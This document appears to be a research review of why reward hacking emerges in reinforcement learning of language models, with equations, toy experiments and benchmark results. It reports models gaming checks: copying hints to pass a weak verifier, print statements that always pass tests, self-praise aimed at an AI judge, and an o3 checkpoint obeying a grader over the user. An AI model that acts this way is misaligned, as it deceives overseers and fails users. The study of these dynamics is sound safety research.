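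Hack bias comes from the exploits that the policy already produces. These exploits also earn reward, so they move the destination of the walk from C towards E, and more exploits move it further. This term is never negative, and it grows with q if the distance between C and E stays the same, so exploits can reinforce their own growth. If leakage is negative, the hacked share grows only once q exceeds the size of the leakage divided by |E − C|².

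### What shared parameters add to the toy case

When honest work, the exploit and failure each have their own logit, hack bias is 2q and leakage is minus the fraction of rejected responses that are outright failures. In the starting policy above, hack bias is 0.24 and leakage is −0.98, so the hacked share falls at first. As outright failures disappear, leakage shrinks towards zero, because the only rejected responses left are honest attempts that went wrong, and these share a logit with the correct ones. Hack bias then outweighs leakage, and the hacked share starts to rise, the same late reversal that the softmax equations gave.

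Leakage can never be positive with separate logits, but it can be in a network, because the network's correct answers and exploits may draw on the same skills or habits.

Leakage matters most for rare exploits. When q is tiny, so is hack bias, and leakage alone determines whether the exploit becomes more common relative to correct answers. If leakage is positive and steady, the logarithm of the ratio between them grows at a rate that does not depend on how rare the exploit is. The delay before the exploit emerges then grows with the logarithm of 1/p0, as under the replicator equation, instead of in proportion to 1/p0. This may partly explain why the delays in Prime Intellect's experiments with rewarded words grew more slowly than the softmax law predicts, although nobody measured leakage in those experiments.

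The condition applies only to the current policy. All three directions change as the network learns, so an exploit that is becoming less likely at one step can become more likely at a later one.

### When reward rises while correctness falls

A growing hacked share does not always mean that the policy is getting worse. The probability of a correct response is p(1 − q), so it changes at the rate

(1 − q) × (rate of change of p) − p × (rate of change of q)

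The first part is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses, and the second is the correctness lost because more of the accepted responses are exploits. Correctness falls when the second part is larger:

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 80% to 90%. If the share of accepted outputs that are hacks rises from 10% to 15% over the same period, the share of all outputs that are correct still rises, from 72% to 76.5%. If the hacked share rises to 25% instead, the correct share falls to 67.5%.

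The average update never lowers the expected reward, so whenever correctness falls along this path, reward rises. We can therefore use the condition to tell when training itself passes through a pair of policies that makes the reward hackable in the sense of Skalse, Howe and colleagues.

It also explains why correctness often falls late in training. When acceptance is close to 100%, correctness is almost exactly 1 − q. Acceptance can rise very little from there, so any further growth in the hacked share, q, lowers correctness.

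### An experiment that varied the leakage

Moya and colleagues tested the equations on a contextual bandit, a task in which the policy receives a prompt and chooses one response. There were eight prompts, each with 16 correct responses, 16 exploits and 16 responses that the verifier rejected. Each response had four numerical features, and the policy had one parameter per feature, shared across all prompts.

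Exploits averaged +1 on one feature, and correct responses averaged −1. The researchers set the initial leakage to +1, −1 or −3 by changing only the average of the rejected responses on that feature. Acceptance always started at 2/3. In a second comparison, they kept the leakage at −1 and varied the initial hacked share.

| Initial hacked share | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
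|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | Rises briefly, then falls |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rises, then falls later |
| 0.3 | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rises throughout |
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rises throughout |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Falls throughout |

The first three policies started with the same shares of correct, exploiting and rejected responses and received the same reward for each kind. They ended up behaving differently because their rejected responses scored differently on the feature. With leakage of +1, rejected responses scored −1.5, so moving away from them took the policy up the scale, towards the exploits. With leakage of −3, rejected responses scored +0.5, so moving away from them took the policy down the scale, towards the correct responses.

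We can also use the equations to find when correctness peaks, if we ignore the small random differences between responses in the same group. With leakage of +1, it peaks almost at once, when acceptance has risen from 67% to about 69%. With leakage of −1, correctness rises from 47% to about 53% and peaks when acceptance reaches about 84%. In that run, leakage stayed near −1 while hack bias kept growing with the hacked share.

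The last two rows show the threshold. With leakage of −1 and a squared distance of 4 between the two accepted groups, the hacked share grows only if it is above 0.25. A policy that starts with a hacked share of 0.1 therefore learns the task, while one that starts at 0.3 eventually shifts to the exploit.

The researchers repeated the comparison of starting shares, replacing the fixed features with a small neural network that learned its own representation of the responses. The network had a single hidden layer of 16 units. The pattern was the same as before. Correctness rose throughout training when the hacked share started at 0.1, rose and then fell when it started at 0.3, and fell throughout when it started at 0.5.

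These experiments confirm that the mechanism works, but the researchers chose the features that produced it. The experiments do not show whether leakage is usually positive or negative in large networks.

### A language model that copied a hint

In the language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B, a very small open-weight model, had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, using a table in the prompt. A correct answer had 12 digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a 12-digit hint in which only the last two digits were correct, so copying the hint earned full reward.

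Before reinforcement learning, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints, and answers with a wrong last digit. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, each with two prompts and eight responses per prompt. The table shows results on test prompts, averaged over five seeds.

| Share of correct, copied and rejected examples | Acceptance | Correctness | Hacked share |
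|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 69.5% to 99.4% | 30.5% to 2.2% | 56.2% to 97.8% |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 80.5% to 98.8% | 31.2% to 0.5% | 61.2% to 99.5% |

The result shows how far an exploit can spread through shared parameters. Each run trained on at most 40 of the 608 training tasks and on none of the test tasks. If each task had its own parameters, training could not have changed the model's answers to the test tasks.

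It provides less evidence about leakage, because the researchers did not measure the two terms in the language model and exploits already made up more than half of the accepted responses at the start. Hack bias alone could explain why the exploits took over, since a hacked share above one half keeps growing even with separate logits. A stronger test would start with a rare exploit and check whether the sign of the leakage predicts how the exploit's share changes.

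### Exploits that work on only some prompts

The hint worked on every task. When an exploit works on only some tasks, training on the others discourages it, as Li, Pandey and Chen found with their multiplication network. Their analysis also gives a rule for whether training reinforces the exploit overall.

Suppose the verifier accepts a fraction V of the policy's responses on every prompt. Where the exploit works, it earns 1 and its advantage is 1 − V. Where it doesn't, it earns 0 and its advantage is −V. Let u be the share of the exploit's probability that falls on prompts where it works, counting each prompt by how strongly its updates carry over to the others. The total push on the exploit from other prompts is then proportional to

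u × (1 − V) − (1 − u) × V = u − V

Shared updates therefore make the exploit more likely while u is greater than the acceptance rate, and less likely once the acceptance rate exceeds u. For example, if the policy tries an exploit equally often on every prompt and it works on half of them, the exploit becomes more likely until the acceptance rate reaches 50%, then less likely. As the policy gets better at the task, an exploit has to work on a larger share of prompts to keep becoming more likely.

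On the map, a failed use of the exploit counts as a rejected response. If the policy often tries the exploit where it doesn't work, N lies close to E, so as the policy learns to avoid failures, it also learns to avoid the exploit.

Li and colleagues measured how similar the updates from different prompts were, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For wrong answers that the verifier accepted, the similarity rose from 0.02 when each answer worked on only one prompt to 0.29 when one answer worked on all 64. For correct answers it was about 0.03, because most prompts have different correct products. Training on one multiplication therefore did little to teach the correct answer to another, but it could do a lot to teach a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every prompt.

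The rule uses the exploit's probability on each prompt, so it also matters where the model already tends to make the mistake. In the original experiment, supervised training had taught the model each wrong answer mainly on the prompts where it would be accepted. When a quarter of the prompts accepted the same wrong answer, 68% of that answer's probability was on those prompts. A follow-up experiment used a model trained to give the wrong answer about equally often on every prompt, and varied only which prompts accepted it. Shared parameters then suppressed the wrong answer more than separate parameters did, except when all prompts accepted it. Even when half the prompts accepted it, sharing lowered the hacked share by a further 7 percentage points.

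A KL penalty weakens this protection because it keeps the model close to its initial behavior, including its mistakes. Training without the penalty nearly eliminated wrong answers that each worked on only one prompt, and accuracy reached 0.978. With a strong penalty (β = 0.3), the hacked share stayed at its initial level and accuracy reached only 0.821.

The rule predicts a direction but doesn't give a precise forecast. It covers only updates to the same wrong answer on other prompts, and Li and colleagues found that other effects of sharing were about as large.

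### Biases in an AI judge

Wang and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen3-4B, in runs that added a bonus for planted biases to an AI judge's score. Their environment, CHERRL, uses the VerInstruct dataset for following instructions and the HealthBench dataset for answering health questions.

The four biases were toward particular words, a tone of blessing or reassurance, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. The favoured words included variants of "empower" in one dataset and closings such as "feel free to ask" in the other. The self-praise was usually a closing note describing the answer as complete and helpful.

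These features can appear in good answers, unlike the exploits in Moya and colleagues' model, but the same idea applies. If good answers tend to have a feature, learning to give good answers should make that feature more common, so the policy should discover the bonus sooner.

Wang and colleagues measured this association over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. They counted an answer as successful if its score without the bonus was above 0.5 out of 1, and calculated

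odds ratio = odds that a successful answer shows the feature / odds that an unsuccessful answer shows it

A ratio of 1 means no association. A ratio of 0.5 means that the odds are half as high for successful answers.

| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
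| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 |

Hacking began later for features that went with worse answers. Across the six runs, the correlation is −0.94, or −0.83 if we compare only ranks. The order of the onsets stayed the same under all twelve pairs of thresholds that the researchers tried. But with six runs, a rank correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and much of the pattern comes from the two self-praise runs.

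The association also seems too weak to explain the whole range of onsets. Suppose answers score either 0 or 1 before the bonus, and half of those without the feature succeed. With an odds ratio of 0.53, about 35% of answers with the feature would succeed, and the 0.5 bonus would put their average reward 0.35 above that of answers without the feature. With a ratio of 1.02, the lead would be about 0.5. In the toy model, this difference would lengthen the time to onset by less than half, whereas the onsets at steps 68 and 478 differ sevenfold. The features' starting frequencies could explain much of the rest, since the experiment did not hold them equal.

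### Changing the size of the bonus

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with smaller and larger bonuses.

| Bonus | Format, VerInstruct: odds ratio | Onset | Words, HealthBench: odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 0.79 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 0.87 | 70 |

CHERRL's figures do not support its conclusion that features with lower odds ratios took longer to discover at every bonus size. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the favoured words had the lower odds ratio but took hold much earlier than the format. The ratio also depends on the period it covers. With the original bonus, measuring over the first 30 steps instead of 60 reverses the order, giving 1.01 for the format and 0.78 for the words. Learning the task could plausibly help a policy find some biases, but CHERRL gives only weak evidence that this odds ratio predicts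 when the policy will find them.

A larger bonus made the onset earlier in both settings. The favoured words did appear sooner, reaching 20% of answers by step 139 with the smallest bonus and by step 80 with the largest. But the format reached 20% of answers at about step 170 with every bonus. Its earlier onset may come from the definition of onset, which requires a certain gap between the scores with and without the bonus. A larger bonus can produce that gap when fewer answers use the format.

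### Finding a bias and exploiting it

Wang and colleagues distinguish how soon a policy discovers a bias from how quickly it then exploits the bias. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of onset. The exception was the format bias, where the share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

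The likely reason is that the format was hard for the model to produce. When asked for each feature, the untrained model produced the favoured words in all 300 attempts, the tone in 99% and self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%. An exploit raises the reward only when the model carries it out properly, so a difficult exploit can spread slowly even after the policy has found it.

Exploitation of the self-praise bias began latest in both datasets, but it also did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, compared with 44.4 with the bias for words, 43.2 with the bias for tone and 36.1 with the bias for self-praise. The untrained model scored 42.8, so training with the self-praise bias gave a worse result than no training.

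## Model capability and length of training

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the format exploit spread slowly because the model often failed to produce the format. A more capable model would probably have produced it more reliably, but it might also have written better honest answers. Capability therefore affects both terms of the payoff gap, a − s, where a is how often the exploit works and s is how often honest attempts succeed.

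The incentive to hack can rise with capability and later fall again. It depends on the gap between how often the model succeeds with an exploit and how often it solves tasks honestly. A weak model might solve 20% of its tasks and succeed with the exploit 10% of the time. The gap is then −0.1, so training favours honest work. A stronger model might solve 50% of the tasks and succeed with the exploit 90% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.4. For a model that solves 98% and always succeeds with the exploit, the gap is only 0.02. Separately, a more capable model may produce the exploit more often before training starts, in which case hacking emerges sooner.

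### Honest ability that keeps an exploit from paying

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) isolated the effect of a model's ability to do a task honestly. In one of their tasks, small language models judged whether a program was correct. The answer "buggy" earned a reward of r if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. The answer "correct" always earned b, because tests cannot prove that a program has no bugs. A model could therefore exploit the reward by calling a buggy program "correct". An honest attempt on a buggy program earns s × r on average, where s is the model's chance of finding an input that fails. This is more than the exploit earns when s × r / b is above 1.

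Tests of this threshold used two coding models, grade-school mathematics, and logic puzzles with the same structure. No run that started with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, defined as honest verdicts on 20% or fewer of the problems where the exploit was available.

When the ratio was below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve in time. On the easier puzzles, at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs first became less honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty. In four control runs, honest verdicts were rewarded at random with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, so getting better at the puzzles did not increase the reward. Honesty collapsed in all four. On harder puzzles, at a ratio of 0.92, improvement came too late. The three ordinary runs ended 20% to 47% honest, and the controls ended at 0.2% or less.

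Prior training also helped. Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded the harder-puzzle model only for answers the checker had confirmed, which raised s from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to the payoff at which the original model had failed, and all three runs stayed at least 67% honest. This is good evidence that honest skill can protect a model from reward hacking, at least when the exploit has a fixed payoff and takes no skill to use.

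Results are less clear when the exploit also takes skill. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents on long projects. Nearly all passed the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden test results shrank as general capability rose but never reached zero. Some of the gap must come from genuine attempts that produced brittle code, so it doesn't measure exploits alone. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak AI judge. The larger models gave better answers according to a stronger panel of judges, but the panel rejected a growing share of the points newly credited by the weak judge, and this share grew at a similar rate at every size.

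Khalifa and colleagues concluded from their HumanEval results that larger and coding-specialised models are more vulnerable to reward hacking. The evidence about size is weak because the three models they compared had 7, 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Sharp drops in small reinforcement learning agents

The classic evidence that capability can make reward hacking worse comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). The researchers tested nine flawed proxy rewards in a traffic simulator, a simulated pandemic, a simulated patient with diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a related measure, and others measured the goal over too small an area or too short a time.

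They then varied four aspects of capability: network size, the number of training steps, how finely the agent could control its actions, and how noisy its observations were. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as capability rose. In four, it fell sharply at some point, which they called a phase transition.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge. A larger one kept its cars stationary on the slip road so that traffic on the motorway kept moving fast. This increased the average speed, but the stationary cars also increased the average journey time.

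The other kinds of capability had similar effects. Longer training could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Finer control over actions left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, testing more of the population gave the agent better information about infections, and the true reward tended to fall.

Beigi and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. Under the same flawed tests, the hack rate reached 0.08 in a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.48 in one with 7 billion and 0.65 in one with 14 billion.

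### How true reward rises and falls over a long run

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for a formula instead of a threshold. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and used those as proxies. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward followed

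gain = d × (α − β × log d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π0)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is always about 2.7 times as far from the starting model. In runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula held throughout, a run that peaked at step 1,000 would be no better than the starting model by about step 2,700.

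Larger proxies had a smaller β, which means a later and higher peak. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same difference between proxy and true reward. This seems to conflict with Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, but two sizes are a small sample. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formula might not hold for policies that could.

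The same rise and fall appears in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, so a less capable model may just hack more crudely.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains part of the curve relating quality to KL divergence. Choosing the best of n random responses produces a KL divergence of about log n from the original policy. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this selection raises quality by about σ√(2 log n), so the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. But a proxy trained on M comparisons has information about a limited number of responses, which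 caps the gain at roughly σ√(2 log M), however far the policy moves.

A designer who wants to move the policy twice as far in KL divergence therefore needs vastly more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, raises log M only from 6.4 to 12.6. With noise-free labels, their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. However, they picked or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy. Their bound also levels off without falling, so it indicates when more optimisation stops helping but not how much harm it then does.

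### When stopping early is provably safe

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a designer can be sure that the true reward has not yet started to fall. They described each policy by its occupancy measure, or how often it takes each action in each state. The possible occupancy measures form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Training on the proxy first moves the policy straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face of the shape, it has to move along that face instead, which may lower the true reward.

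Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. If the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, then in the worst case it moves at φ + θ to the true reward. Progress is guaranteed only while that sum is below 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × (the steepest possible gain)

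With θ = 30 degrees, training should stop once the proxy rises less than half as fast as it could in open space.

In the toy case, the proxy rewards for failure, honest work and the exploit are 0, 0.8 and 1, and the true rewards are 0, 0.8 and 0. The angle between the two reward functions is about 71 degrees. Starting from equal probabilities, steepest ascent first eliminates failures, leaving 44% honest work and 56% exploits, and the true reward rises from 0.27 to 0.36. After that, the proxy reward can rise only if exploits replace honest work, so the rule stops training. The guarantee holds, but the final policy still exploits the reward more than half the time.

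Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small grid worlds and other simple environments with randomly drawn rewards. Without it, the true reward fell at some stage in 19.3% of their experiments. With it, the true reward never fell, but stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires a correct upper bound on θ and the policy's occupancy measure. Neither is easy to get for a language model, so the result is more useful for explaining why the true reward starts to fall than for deciding when to stop training.

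### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares two large language models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3's post-training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Both worked as agents with a command line and Python, on tasks such as cleaning data or speeding up a program. Shortcuts were available, including files with precomputed answers and checks that tested only an output's format. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

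These intervals match about 275 scored runs per model, with roughly two exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero. Chance in sampling the tasks can't explain this difference. But the benchmark also lists a separate rate for V3 in each of four task families, between 0.4% and 0.8%, and two exploits are far too few to support such precise rates.

The comparison shows that size and pretraining alone don't determine how often a model hacks. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference, because the rest of post-training differed too. V3's fine-tuning may have suppressed exploits that the pretrained model already used. Testing the pretrained model and checkpoints from R1-Zero's training on the same tasks would help settle this.

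Results for other models, from 2024 and 2025, suggest that capability alone is a poor predictor.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 exploited the tasks. The benchmark paper attributes this to differences in post-training, which is plausible, but the companies don't publish enough about their methods for anyone to check.

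### Does a sudden onset need a capability threshold?

Self-reinforcing growth can produce a sharp drop at a certain model size even when smaller models have all the necessary skills. The two-action softmax model illustrates this when the payoff gap is 0.2 and every run stops after 1,000 time units.

| Exploit's starting rate | Rate when training stops |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.17% |
| 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.25% | 12% |
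| 0.3% | 98% |

If an exploit's starting rate rises gradually with model size, the larger models will seem to have crossed a threshold, but the exploit that starts at 0.1% would also take over if the run lasted about three times as long. In that longer run, it would stay below 1% for nine tenths of the time it takes to reach parity, and then rise steeply. A small evaluation would probably miss it while it was below 1%.

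There can also be a real threshold, because the best available behaviour switches from honest work to the exploit when a − s changes from negative to positive, even if both a and s change smoothly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes runs that might fit this. Two small models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, went back to honest solutions at about step 10, and began to hack successfully from about step 25, using print statements that always passed. The pattern appeared in all five seeds for both models. The paper suggests that the models learned what a passing output looks like from honest practice. But the print statements might also have been a rare behaviour from the start, which became common once training had discouraged the versions of the hack that failed.

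The simplest way to tell these explanations apart is to ask the starting model for the exploit and count how often it works. If the model can already write the print statements on request, it didn't need to learn to do so in training. It also may not need to understand an exploit to use it. In the sorting example from Beigi and colleagues, the model used the always-equal object at step 40 while judging the solution correct. It did not state that this failed to solve the problem until step 140.

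Researchers could also measure the exploit's rate long before onset. In the two-action model, one divided by the rate falls in a nearly straight line while the exploit is rare. A missing skill would instead leave the rate flat until the skill appears. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.17% would take tens of thousands of responses per checkpoint, since 1,000 responses would contain one or two exploits at either rate. Outright failures and shared parameters can also bend the line, so a curved line alone would not be conclusive.

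Deng and colleagues provide indirect evidence that hacking emerges through growth in responses the model already gives. Their simulator tracks only the probabilities of correct, hacking and other responses on each prompt, and how each batch changes them. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, gave it the starting rates of a 4-billion-parameter model, and predicted the larger model's median onset with a typical error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of the larger model to predict the others gave an error of 23.5%. Onset in the larger model therefore didn't depend on any new skill that the simulator would have missed. However, the smaller model could already use the loopholes tested, so the result provides little evidence about exploits that only a large model can carry out.

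A more direct experiment would train a model with a secure verifier for several hundred steps and only then introduce the flaw. If onset depends on the exploit's growth from its starting rate, the exploit should then take about as long to emerge as in any run with the same starting rate and payoff gap. If onset depends on skill gained during training, hacking should start much sooner after the flaw is introduced than it does in a run that had the flaw from the beginning. Beigi and colleagues switched rewards partway through training, and hacking returned quickly when they restored the flawed tests. But those models had already trained on the flawed tests, so the quick return fits both explanations.

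## Varied training environments and general reward-seeking

Training on a flawed reward can teach a model one exploit, such as replacing the file that contains the tests. It can also teach the model to work out what the grader (whatever scores its responses) will reward and then do that, a general habit researchers call reward-seeking. An exploit works only where its flaw exists, but a reward-seeking model can look for flaws in environments it has never seen.

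*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. The user asked for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model decided to disregard the user and satisfy the grader.

Neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. A model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped is hacking its reward, but it may do so out of habit, without considering the grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it expects the grader to reward good behaviour. An exploit that spreads to new tasks is therefore weak evidence of reward-seeking. Either a general interest in reward or a habit of cutting corners could explain why the Countdown-Code models went on to hard-code answers elsewhere, and why MacDiarmid and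 colleagues observed wider misbehaviour.

### Selection among patterns of thought

The behavioural selection model is a way of predicting which motives and habits training will strengthen. It treats the network as a mixture of patterns of thought, such as "do what the user wants", "skip the difficult tests" or "find out what the grader checks". A pattern becomes more common to the extent that the behaviour it produces earns reward, starting from however common it was before training. Under the replicator law, the two influences simply add up:

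log odds of the pattern now = log odds at the start + accumulated lead in reward

Reward depends only on behaviour, so training cannot distinguish between two patterns that produce the same responses. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, trying to help the user earns the same reward as trying to please the grader. The ratio of the two patterns then stays fixed under the replicator law, while the softmax law favours whichever started out more common.

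A flawed reward can favour reward-seeking over trying to do the task well. For example, if a test checks for the wrong answer, a model that tries to write correct code will fail it, while a model that tries to score well may pass. But a collection of narrow habits, one for each kind of flaw, could earn just as much. *Physics of RL* points out that, in the extreme case, a model could memorise a table of good actions for every training environment without ever representing the concept of reward. High reward alone therefore doesn't show that a model is seeking reward. The outcome also depends on how likely each behaviour was before training, and narrow habits have an advantage in speed, because following one takes less reasoning than working out what a grader will reward.

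### Skill, learnability and transfer

In *Physics of RL*, Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, turns this argument into equations. The model sorts rollouts into those that involve reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't. The average reward in one environment is then

R = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, a is the average reward of rollouts that use it, and b is the average reward of the rest. *Physics of RL* calls a the reward-seeking skill and b the local skill, because b comes from habits that work in one environment but may not help in others. The difference a − b is the skill gap. In the toy case, a reward-seeker that always finds the exploit earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.8, so the gap is 0.2.

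Unlike the payoffs in the toy case, both skills improve with practice. Each skill improves at a rate set by its learnability and proportional to the share of rollouts that use it, so a rare pattern of thought gets little practice. Either skill can eventually reach full reward.

Training in one environment can also change how a model behaves in others. The model may become more inclined to think about reward in those environments, it may get better at seeking it there, or the skills it learned in the first environment may carry over.

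In a single environment, a rare tendency to seek reward can take over in two ways. It may start with a skill advantage and spread before local skill catches up, or it may start with no advantage but improve quickly enough to gain one. Reward-seeking stays rare if local skill improves fast enough to close the gap before it spreads.

### Why variety helps a rare pattern

Training in more environments can favor general reward-seeking over local skills. If each environment requires its own skill but the inclination to think about reward is the same in all of them, every environment reinforces that inclination, while each skill is practiced in only one.

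A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. It assumes that reward-seeking earns 0.2 more than local habits in every environment until local skill catches up and the lead disappears. If inclination transfers fully, reward-seeking spreads N times as fast with N environments as with one. The table gives the number of environments reward-seeking needs to reach 50% before its lead disappears. Local skill catches up after 100 time units in the softmax column and 10 in the replicator column, so that both columns start from the same number.

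| Initial probability of reward-seeking | Environments needed, softmax law | Environments needed, replicator law |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 26 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 5 |

Under the softmax law, a pattern that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments. The boundary between the two outcomes is therefore nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

*Physics of RL* also finds a nearly straight boundary. It defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over, and finds that this number rises as the initial probability falls. The calculation above suggests that the shape of the boundary depends on the learning law. Under the replicator law, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, so the boundary curves. Nobody knows which law better describes a large network, so the straight boundary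 is less certain than the general direction of the effect.

Meinke also simulated environments that differ from one another, representing each as a random point in an abstract space. Training transferred more between nearby points. Initial skills, learnabilities and inclinations varied at random. The simulations covered up to 10,000 environments and three arrangements of points, two in four dimensions and one in 100 dimensions. The boundary had a similar slope in all three. Only the slopes are informative, because Meinke rescaled the distances in each arrangement to bring the critical diversity into a convenient range. A developer therefore can't use the model to determine whether 100 environments are safe and 1,000 are not.

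### Assumptions and objections

The effect of variety depends mainly on transfer. If only a tenth of the inclination to seek reward carries over between environments, a pattern that starts at 0.1% needs about 245 environments instead of 26. If local skill transfers as well as reward-seeking, the lead disappears N times sooner and variety makes no difference. *Physics of RL* states a slightly weaker condition for its simulations, that reward-seeking must bring an advantage on average and transfer at least as well as local skill.

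Real coding environments could easily violate this condition, because programming skill and the habit of running the tests both carry over between problems. One commenter on *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic also generalises well without being a form of reward-seeking. Varied training should favour every strategy that works widely, including careful honest work, but the model does not include general honest skills as a separate category.

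Another commenter wanted the model to include how much training a skill takes to learn. If reward-seeking works in every environment, it can replace many environment-specific skills with less training, and should spread even if it is very rare at first. But if a reward-seeker still needs the specific skill to solve each task, thinking about the grader adds effort and gains nothing. The second case seems likely unless the rewards contain exploits, in which case thinking about the grader can earn reward that skill at the task does not provide.

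The model also assumes that getting better at a task honestly doesn't improve the reward-seeking rollouts. Meinke calls this assumption unrealistic and notes that relaxing it would make reward-seeking take over more easily, since a reward-seeker could then use skills learned honestly. Another objection is that, while thinking about reward might help a model discover good strategies, a narrower motive might lead it to the best strategy sooner.

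The definition of reward-seeking also drew criticism. Meinke explained in the comments that the theory doesn't cover how a network thinks of reward, or whether the resulting behaviour is good or bad. It distinguishes only between actions that happen to earn reward and actions that follow from thinking about how the grader works. A network that thinks about the grader might still do exactly what its developers wanted. One reader objected that this distinction confuses whether the network plans ahead with whether it treats the reward process as something it could change.

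*Physics of RL* proposes testing the theory on language models whose starting conditions researchers control. The researchers would fine-tune a model so that thinking about reward brings a known advantage, make such reasoning more frequent at the start, and then train the model on one environment or several. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should take over from a lower starting frequency when there are more environments.

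Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, covers any trait that becomes more common during training, not only reward-seeking. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework is meant to help developers find the pressure that spreads a misaligned trait and change it, instead of suppressing its effects. The researchers tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

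### Variety when the amount of training is fixed

In the table above, every environment gets the same amount of training, so 26 environments require 26 times as much in total as one. If a developer divides one run among them, every rollout still reinforces the general pattern, which spreads at its original speed, but each local skill gets only 1/26 of the practice and takes 26 times as long to catch up. The number of environments needed is therefore the same.

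The run must also be long enough. Under the softmax law, a pattern that starts at 0.1% with a lead of 0.2 needs about 2,530 time units to reach 50%. Varied training makes the advantage last longer, but it doesn't make the pattern spread faster in a run of fixed size.

This may help explain why EleutherAI struggled so much to produce reward hacking with 26 types of exploit. A general habit of looking for exploits would have earned reward from all of them, but it may have occurred too rarely to become common before the run ended.

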